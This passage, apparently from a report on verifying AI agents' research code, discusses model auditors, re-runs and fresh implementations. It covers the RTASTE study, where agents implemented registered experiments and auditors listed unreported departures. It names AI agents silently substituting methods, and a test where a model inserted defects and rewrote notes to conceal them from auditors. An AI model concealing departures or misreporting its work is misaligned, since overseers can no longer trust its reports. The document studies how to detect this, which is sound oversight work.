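| ReAgent | 23 of 28 | 16 of 68 | 87 of 96 |
| Codex | 19 of 28 | 47 of 68 | 76 of 96 |
| Reading-only audit | 28 of 28 | 66 of 68 | Not applicable |

ReAgent read the code and found seven of the eight discrepancies that reproduction alone would have missed. Its decisions about the code were right for 78% of the repositories, slightly better than the 71% that a system would get by never flagging anything. Because 16 of its 39 flags were false alarms, a flag is only a reason to look at the code. The results come from one research system and from the half of its repositories that were complete enough to check, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

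### Listing every departure

In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) combined a re-run with an audit of the method. Six models proposed small experiments based on recent papers about language processing. Each proposal became a registration, a written plan that fixed the method, data, controls, statistic and threshold before anything ran. A separate agent then had to implement the experiment as registered.

The agents delivered 412 of 415 experiments. Kanke deleted the results that came with each one and ran its code again on a machine the agent had never used. Of the 407 experiments with both an original and a repeated value, 335 gave identical values, and 403 either passed the registered threshold both times or failed it both times. These figures show that the code was stable. Three model auditors, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, assessed whether it implemented the registration.

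Each auditor saw the registration, the agent's notes, the files and the output of the re-run. It was told to list every departure from the registration, including any the agent had not reported, and to say whether each could have changed the result. The auditor then decided whether the experiment was faithful to its registration and whether its evidence was valid. By majority vote, 369 of the 412 experiments passed on both counts.

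For checking a method, the list of departures is more useful than the final decision. Kanke's auditors could call an experiment faithful despite a departure that probably didn't change the reported value. That rule is reasonable when the purpose of the experiment is to obtain the value. But replacing bottom-up merge sort with top-down merge sort never changes the sorted list, so an implementation with that replacement could count as faithful under the same rule.

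To test the auditors, Kanke had another model insert one defect into a copy of each of ten experiments and rewrite the notes to conceal it. A majority of the auditors flagged eight of the ten copies and none of the originals. With only ten experiments, the true detection rate could be as low as 44%, and the false-alarm rate as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level.

The auditors often disagreed about faithfulness. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.09 and 0.32 for the three pairs of auditors. Kappa tends to be low when most cases receive the same answer, which may partly explain the low values. In every experiment, one of the three auditors was the same model that wrote the code, running in a new context. No human experts judged the experiments, so the auditors' error rate on ordinary departures is unknown.

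### Choosing a re-check

Besides using a second model or a re-run, a person can ask someone who hasn't seen the agent's program to write a new implementation from the specification, or can consult a human expert.

| Re-check | Cost in the available examples | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model reads the work | Not reported separately | Where the artefact departs from the specification | It may share the agent's misreading, and it raises false alarms |
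| Re-run on a clean machine | About 8 minutes of GPU time for each of Kanke's experiments | Whether the delivered code produces the reported result | It repeats any method substitution |
| Fresh implementation | A median of 12 minutes for an agent on Kanke's experiments | What the specified method yields | It can contain its own errors, and different methods can give the same result |
| Human expert | Two weeks to compare the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code | Whether the agent used the intended method, if the expert knows what was intended | It is slow, and experts also overlook faults |

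Kanke's cost of about $3 to $5 per experiment covers proposing, implementing and re-running experiments designed to fit on one GPU for 45 minutes. But re-running a large training experiment can cost as much as the original, and reimplementing a large program from scratch can take weeks.

A second model is the easiest checker to make more independent. The person can choose one from another provider, give it the written specification and the artefact without the agent's summary, and ask for a list of departures from the specification with line numbers. The person can then quickly confirm or reject each one. As with tests, the person should first try the model on programs whose algorithms are known.

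A fresh implementation is most useful when the specified method and its likely substitutes give different results, as in many statistical analyses. If the agent reports an effect of 0.30 and a fresh implementation of the paper's procedure gives 0.18, one of them is wrong, though the cause may be a bug rather than a substitution. Matching values are weaker evidence, because the agent might have left out an exclusion rule that removes only two of 1,000 participants and barely affects the estimate. Comparing intermediate results, such as the number of participants after each exclusion, would reveal the omission.

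For some purposes, the fresh implementation also removes the need to find out what the original agent did. A researcher who only wants the result of the published analysis can use the new one, once somebody has checked that the new program follows the published procedure.

Human experts are not automatically independent either, as Knight and Leveson's students showed. The most valuable human checker is the person who gave the instruction, because nobody else can say for certain whether the ban on library sorts was supposed to include `heapq.merge`. That person can answer in a minute before the agent starts, but if the question comes up only after three models have approved the program, the agent may have to rewrite the merge.
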